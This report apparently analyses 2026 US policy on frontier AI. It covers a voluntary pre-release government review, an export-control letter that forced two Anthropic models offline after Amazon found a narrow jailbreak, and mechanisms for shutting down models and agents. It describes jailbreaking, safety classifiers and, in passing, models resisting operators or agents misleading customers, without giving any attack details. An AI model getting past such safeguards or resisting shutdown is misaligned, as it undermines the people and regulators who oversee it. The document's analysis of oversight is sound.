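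Trump signed the revised order in private twelve days later, as NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) reported. The revised order shortened the review period from 90 days to 30.

The White House did not connect the order to the Bartiromo interview. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists Trump's earlier actions on AI, from the cancellation of Biden's policies to the March 2026 legislative framework, but does not mention the April remark, a kill switch or Mythos. Both the fact sheet and the order refer only to new "national security considerations" that come with more capable AI.

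The link to Mythos comes from reporters. O'Brien traced the plans for the order to Anthropic's April announcement and the bank meeting that followed, and Axios' sources said Mythos was among the concerns at the cyber director's meetings. This is good evidence that Mythos prompted the order. Mythos also prompted Bartiromo's question, so the remark and the order have a common cause. That would explain why they came close together even if neither led to the other.

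### How a model goes through the process

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out the process for new models. It starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. Three departments develop the benchmark and set a threshold: the Treasury; the Pentagon, through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the military's most sensitive networks; and Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The director of the NSA decides whether a model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting White House advisers and the head of CISA.

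The threshold is based only on cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to resist its operators, would not qualify on those grounds. The threshold is also secret, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore have to ask whether its unfinished model is covered, which the voluntary framework allows as a first step.

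If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to what the order calls "other trusted partners", meaning the companies and institutions that get it early. Most accounts, including the Associated Press's, describe this period as the month before public release. The public might have to wait longer, since the order sets no interval between the partners' access and everyone else's.

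The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which is the order's clearest explanation of what early access is for. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The plan resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April, except that the government would also get early access and have some influence over who got it next.

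The order does not specify what officials should do with a bad result. It sets no pass mark and does not require officials to recommend for or against release. It also does not require the developer to fix any problems officials find.

The order also moved the main work of government testing away from CAISI, which had been testing models for the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the order only requires the other departments to consult that institute's director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. If so, the public would get less information about dangerous models even as the government arranged to collect more.

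### If the developer ignores a bad result

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model called Kestrel. It asks the government whether the order covers Kestrel, the NSA's director decides it does, and the developer gives the government access for 30 days. In the third week, testers find that Kestrel can break into the control systems of regional electric utilities with little human help. They tell the developer and ask it to hold Kestrel back until the utilities have repaired their systems. The developer thinks the testers are exaggerating, has a competitor about to launch, and releases Kestrel as planned.

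The developer has not violated the order, and nobody could fine it for releasing Kestrel or require it to switch the model off. Officials could warn the utilities and try to speed up the repairs. The attorney general could prosecute anyone who later used Kestrel to break into a computer, and section 4 makes such cases a priority. That section also contains the order's only mention of AI agents, the systems Bartiromo had asked about, and it concerns people who use agents to access data unlawfully. A company that expected the review to find problems could also have skipped it.

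The order does not let the government delay, recall or shut down a model. Clause 3(c) also provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

This clause gives developers less protection than it appears to. It stops officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still restrict a model under other laws. The White House's fact sheet omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise sound broader. Section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, so officials alarmed about Kestrel could turn to export controls, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the signing in a letter to Anthropic about two of its models. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court. If the government asked for a sixth week with Kestrel, the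 developer could refuse, but it could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

### The deadlines and the clearinghouse

Trump gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of the work, which meant 2 July and 1 August.

| Due | Task | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA |
| 2 July | Issue directives on defending civilian agencies' systems, and widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA |
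| 2 July | Give priority to defending military and national security systems | The Pentagon and the Committee on National Security Systems |
| 2 July | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | The White House budget office |
| 1 August | Develop the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| 1 August | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | The federal personnel office |

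The clearinghouse is a response to a problem that Mythos had made urgent. AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and many organisations may be scanning the same software at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which matter most, and help distribute the repairs. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

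The White House announced it on 14 July under the name "Gold Eagle", twelve days after the deadline. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as the agencies carrying it out. According to CyberScoop, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving intelligence on flaws and deciding which to repair first, so work may have begun before the announcement. Repairing flaws could make a dangerous model less harmful by leaving it fewer to exploit, even if the model were stolen or foreign and no American official could turn it off.

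The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but declined to publish it, so outsiders could not check the claim.

### The unpublished framework

The order requires the benchmark to be classified but does not require the framework to be secret. A White House official acknowledged the difference in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that something being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t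 happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended.

Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The companies seem to have accepted the process in principle, but it is hard to know what they promised to do.

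Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who talked to reporters after the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review the models and encouraged companies to submit versions that are nearly final. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

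The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies afterwards. Including them would probably have done little about the models that most worry officials in Washington, because those come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have no reason to submit their models voluntarily. It could have mattered for American developers that publish their weights.

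Axios also reported that "employees would be limited" from using a model during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company would partly stop using its most capable system for up to a month, which is the closest the arrangement comes to a temporary off-switch. The limit would also address a gap in many earlier proposals, since companies often use models internally long before releasing them. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the limit may apply to government employees, or to both groups. The published reports do not make clear which. In either case, a company that had volunteered could presumably withdraw.

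Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the review itself. Forlini quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Smaller developers told Nolan they worried that customers might come to prefer models the government had approved.

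Secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, since a published test of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score well or badly on it. It is much harder to justify hiding who qualifies as a trusted partner or who can extend a review. In August, officials told companies they would hold a public event about the framework that month. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

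### GPT-5.6, before the framework existed

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, more than a month before officials finished the framework, is the best evidence of what voluntary review meant in practice. The company had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information summarised by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

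OpenAI complied reluctantly. Altman posted that the limited launch was "bad news", and the company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", in a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Later that month, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model for review before release.

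The government thus delayed the general release of a frontier model by about two weeks without using any power in the June order. OpenAI could have refused, as the imaginary developer of Kestrel did, but it made its decision two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to take a competitor's models off the market.

### Was it a reversal?

Even lawyers who agreed on what the order contained disagreed about its significance. Daily and colleagues called it the administration's "most comprehensive action on AI governance to date". Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, called it a "significant shift" from putting innovation first. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) called it "light-touch". Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls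 for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thought it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight and advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

The White House denied that it had changed its mind about regulation. On the day of the signing it posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," and said that such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The denial is accurate but narrow, since the order concerns only the models most capable in cyber operations and hardly anyone had accused the White House of overseeing all new models.

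Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". His description is about half right. Biden's order had required developers to report their test results but had not obliged them to hand over their models. Trump's order allows officials to run their own tests, but only on models that developers choose to submit. CAISI was already running such tests under voluntary agreements that dated back to Biden's time. The order added a role for the security agencies, a secret threshold and the president's public backing. It was a large change from Trump's rhetoric of 2025 but a modest one from what his officials had been doing all along.

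The order's libertarian critics worried less about its text than about how officials would use their discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute considered it "a step in the right direction" and was glad that it was voluntary, but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was involuntary licensing, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June had proved it. In August Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had supported the administration's campaign against state laws, said the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

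The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argued that no single step had created a licensing system but that the steps together amounted to one, because the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The GPT-5.6 episode fits that argument well, although OpenAI did not say that it had complied out of fear, and it had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The critics have good grounds for saying that officials controlled a release. Their claim that the June order gave officials this control is weaker, since the threat came from export law, which the order did not change.

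Others thought the order did too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. The Republican senator Josh Hawley supported its aims but said "I would go farther", and pointed to a bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and compel developers of advanced AI to take part. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view, instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus".

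Compulsory testing alone would stop the developer of Kestrel from avoiding the review, but the developer could still release the model without waiting for permission. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to give the executive branch the missing power to restrict a model temporarily. Its proposal would have required officials to disclose each restriction and let developers challenge it in court.

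## The June 2026 export-control letter that took two models offline

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. On 12 June, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the public did not get Claude Fable 5 back until 1 July. The government had taken a frontier model off the market against its developer's wishes, which in April had looked close to impossible without a new statute. Lutnick relied on an old statute meant for goods and technology that cross borders, and lawyers doubt that it covers what he did.

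### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had "classifiers", smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the programme it had begun in April.

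Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of every leading developer's models.

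On Friday, officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The two sides disagree about how much time he had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes, and that nobody in government had previously mentioned a threat to national security. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and had turned to export controls as a last resort. Both accounts may be true, if the 90 minutes came at the end of a day of calls. Even by the government's account, the order came little more than a day after Jassy's warning.

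Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported that both models were offline by 10 p.m.; the R Street Institute said "by midnight". Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

The letter was dated 12 June 2026. That date appears on the copy Bloomberg obtained, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters, which also obtained the letter, gave the same date, as did Anthropic that night. Some accounts are vague or wrong about the date. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5*, put the order at "around 12 June", and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* gave "Friday (June 13)", but 13 June 2026 was a Saturday.

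### Why a rule about foreigners stopped the models for everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. To change them for everyone, BIS normally publishes a proposal and takes comments. But it can also tell one company, in a private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once.

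Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters typically named particular buyers and often came before a broader public rule. The letter to Anthropic named no buyers and required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, called the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

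A foreign person, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Location makes no difference, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French student using Fable in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers were therefore in the same position as a user in Paris.

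Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Business customers made the problem worse because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, a company might have built Fable into its sales software or its own AI agents, which then passed along requests from staff of several nationalities. Because a mistake could lead to prosecution, shutting the models down for everyone was the safest way to comply that evening.

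Shutting down access may also have served a political purpose, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes in passing. It made American customers feel the order as sharply as foreign ones. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, so in principle it could have kept some American partners connected. But those partners also employ foreigners, and Lutnick explicitly exempted these employees when he later restored the partners' access, which suggests that their employment had been a real obstacle.

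### Whether using a model is an export

The government did not publish the letter, so lawyers at first had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Three days after the shutdown, Rozenshtein (2026) correctly guessed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter under the export regulations. Bloomberg published the letter's text the next day. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two provisions that Lutnick had cited.

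One is a regulation, section 744.22, on exports that might help military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to cut off the whole world, allies included, and did not explain how those countries' spies would use the models. The other is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in that section. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

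The published text therefore shows which provisions Lutnick invoked, but lawyers still have to infer why a person who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export, which is the most important step in his reasoning. The weights never left Anthropic's control. Rozenshtein thought the most natural reading was that the weights are the controlled technology. On that reading, the only foreigners who received it were employees with direct access to the weights.

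The regulations offer little support for a broader reading. Harvard Law Review pointed out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source from it. In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, and its supporters evidently thought the existing law was inadequate.

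Commerce could reply in two ways. It could point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But distillation resembles reverse-engineering object code, which the rules do not treat as a release. Rozenshtein raised a better argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helps someone build such a tool might itself be an export.

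But that theory covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. It could justify a blanket ban only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Putting model weights on the public list of controlled items would have been a clearer route, but the administration had given that up when it rescinded Biden's diffusion rule.

Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible", though he had not yet been able to read the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to test the legal theory behind them.

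### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advised the White House, gave the fullest account of the government's case. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quoted Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning.

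Officials had also worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relayed a Washington Post report that the administration had approved access for 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. But the Post reported that the episode damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish its basis. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

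The earlier worry about some of the partners helps to explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. The partners were supposed to have Mythos 5 without most of Fable's filters, so a hole in those filters was hardly a reason to take it from them.

Anthropic argued from the first night that the jailbreak was narrow. Its staff had seen a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, the company said, no developer could release a new one.

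Two weeks later, after studying Amazon's report, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. But every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own smaller models. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

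Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But the tests are easy to repeat, the government had the means to repeat them, and none of the officials who defended the order has offered a result that contradicts them. Anthropic was very probably right about the jailbreak, and officials could have learned this on the Friday by trying the same prompts on a few competing models.

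Their more general fear was better founded. The model behind Fable's filters could, by Anthropic's description, find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and a small gap in the filters might have been a sign of larger ones. Anthropic expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It relied on making such attacks difficult and on monitoring users to stop the ones that succeeded. Whether that is enough protection for a product with hundreds of millions of users is a judgement about acceptable risk, and there are good reasons not to leave it to the company selling the product.

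In its statement announcing the shutdown, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company objected that Lutnick's letter contained neither a process nor any facts.

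### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarised, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently build. By Thursday 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei stayed in the background while a co-founder, Tom Brown, met Lutnick, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction.

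Lutnick gave way in two stages. On Friday 26 June he wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including government agencies. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Mythos came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about knowing who the users were. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

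On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fable had been unavailable for 18 to 19 days. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models".

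Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also made Fable refuse harmless requests from programmers more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research.

With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first measure. If officials had used such a scale on 12 June, they would have had to compare Fable with other models before acting.

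The promise about future models went well beyond repairing a filter. Lutnick had used a control on two models to gain a say in the release of later ones. His explanation on X was even vaguer. He said the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which further partners, at home and abroad, should get Mythos 5.

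### The letter as a kill switch

Rozenshtein called the letter's effect a "global kill switch", and the name fits its speed, since Anthropic stopped two models worldwide within about five hours of receiving the letter. Lutnick made a threat, and the company, not the government, shut the models down. It could do so because it and its cloud partners ran them for every user. The same letter could not have recalled an open-weight model. A developer willing to risk prosecution could also have left its model running and argued in court that access is not an export.

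The letter restricted who could use the models but did not order anyone to switch them off. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept running both inside the company, and a developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order would not have stopped American criminals from using the models, or an AI agent from doing damage through an American's account. The shutdown was total only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, and every large developer now has a reason to learn how. Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to review which of their staff and systems could reach controlled models. If developers learn to sort users this way, a second letter of the same kind may interrupt much less of the models' use.

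Rozenshtein observed that an export control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, since many people at American AI companies are foreign nationals. The 12 June letter covered all of them, and Lutnick did not exempt them until two weeks later.

The order was to last "until further notice", and Lutnick did not state what level of danger had triggered it or what would end it. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had only telephone calls and no hearing before the order took effect. On 18 June the four House members asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

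Even when an emergency order cannot wait for a hearing, the power to issue it could come with a published test of what counts as an emergency, a hearing within days, and a date on which the order lapses unless renewed. The lack of these safeguards is part of why House members later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act as a clearer power.

The order also cut off people whom officials presumably wanted to protect. Glasswing partners lost the tool they were using to find flaws in their own systems. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter, dated 14 June, asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new way of assessing AI risks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it went offline. Fortune (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed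 the danger of relying on a few American suppliers. These losses are a serious objection to using an export-control letter this way again, because an ally that has lost a service overnight will look for one that Washington cannot turn off, and a Chinese open-weight model is an obvious candidate.

Kessler still indicated in July that BIS might use such a letter again. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. An unnamed official had told Axios in June that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. These remarks are the best support for critics who called the voluntary review a licensing system in disguise. They also suggest that officials valued the letter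 mainly as a threat. At the same hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Whether officials singled Anthropic out

Many observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again, three months after it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This was easy to believe because only Anthropic is known to have received a letter, although Jassy had warned about every developer's models. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Fable had done, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. On the Sunday after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that "every passing day" proved this right (Fortune, 2026). He was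 referring to the earlier ban, but he was clearly pleased about the shutdown. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and a fair amount of evidence supports him. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, though it also competes with the company. Bessent, who received the warning, had been leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, and had no obvious part in the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not need the same treatment because none had reached the level of Mythos. That reason is coherent, and Anthropic's own publicity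 supports it. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quoted, said that a company that calls its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually.

The specific behaviour in Amazon's report did not depend on Mythos-level skill, so the official's reason holds only as a judgement about what else the filters might be blocking.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, on the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls, also counts against the theory of a vendetta. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties. But OpenAI complied before its launch, whereas Anthropic had already released Fable and, according to Sacks, refused to withdraw it. Asked about Jassy, Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. Publishing that assessment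 would do the most to settle the question, but Commerce has not done so.

Most likely, officials were genuinely alarmed and gave Anthropic much less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they liked. That falls short of retaliation, but it is a good reason to want written criteria, which would have made it harder for officials to act on a grudge and helped them show that they had not.

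### Trump's part

Lutnick signed the letters, and published accounts of 11 and 12 June place Bessent and other officials on phone calls, but not the president. Reuters wrote that "Trump ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals" in a report carried by Aaj TV as *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (2026). However, the report gives no details of such an instruction, and reporters often use a president's name to mean his administration.

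Trump later spoke of the order as his administration's act. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, after a meeting that included Amodei, he said that negotiations were "going fine" (Holland, 2026). In an interview published two days later by Axios (2026), Marc Caputo asked whether he considered Anthropic or its chief executive a national security threat. Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He called Amodei "nice" and "smart" and said that he had responded quickly because of the liability, adding that "people get put in prison immediately for that". California Insider quoted Trump as also saying in the interview that "we didn't like what they were doing" and that the company had behaved responsibly "to our request".

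Trump therefore knew about the order within days, understood that it carried criminal penalties, and approved of it. This is much better evidence that he was willing to stop a model than his three words to Bartiromo. It does not show that he started the process or that the April remark influenced it. Officials attributed the order to the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. Neither they nor Trump mentioned a kill switch in the remarks that reporters quoted.

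Caputo also asked about the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic in February. "I have the power to use a lot of things," Trump replied, "but I'm not sure I have to do that." He said he did not want to shut Anthropic down, because America was beating China "by a lot". He had used the same phrase in April, right after agreeing that there should be a kill switch.

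## How an advanced AI system can be shut down

Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter because the company and its cloud partners ran every copy. Withdrawing a model from all customers is one of five ways to stop an AI system, which the table lists from narrowest to widest.

| What people stop | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
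| One session or agent | The business that runs the agent | Seconds, once someone decides | The agent's other tasks |
| The agent's accounts and credentials | The business's administrators | Seconds if they revoke the credentials, otherwise when these expire | Anything else that uses the same credentials |
| A model's service to all customers | The developer and the cloud companies that host the model | About five hours in June 2026 | Every product built on the model |
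| Servers or a whole data centre | The company that operates the site | Minutes at one site | Other work on the same machines |
| Chips that need a licence to run (proposed) | Whoever issues the licences | Up to the length of a licence, perhaps days | All work on those chips |

### One agent and its credentials

An AI agent works in a loop. A program sends a request to a model, carries out the action specified in the reply, and includes the result in the next request. The agent's owner can stop the loop by ending the program or blocking its requests to the model.

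MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch stops an AI agent by blocking requests. An operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts the agent off at once. An on-call engineer can trigger either one from a chat program such as Slack, and a single command reverses it. MuleSoft says that on most other platforms the only remedy is to redeploy the whole system the agents run on, which is too slow when an agent is already misleading customers or running up a bill.

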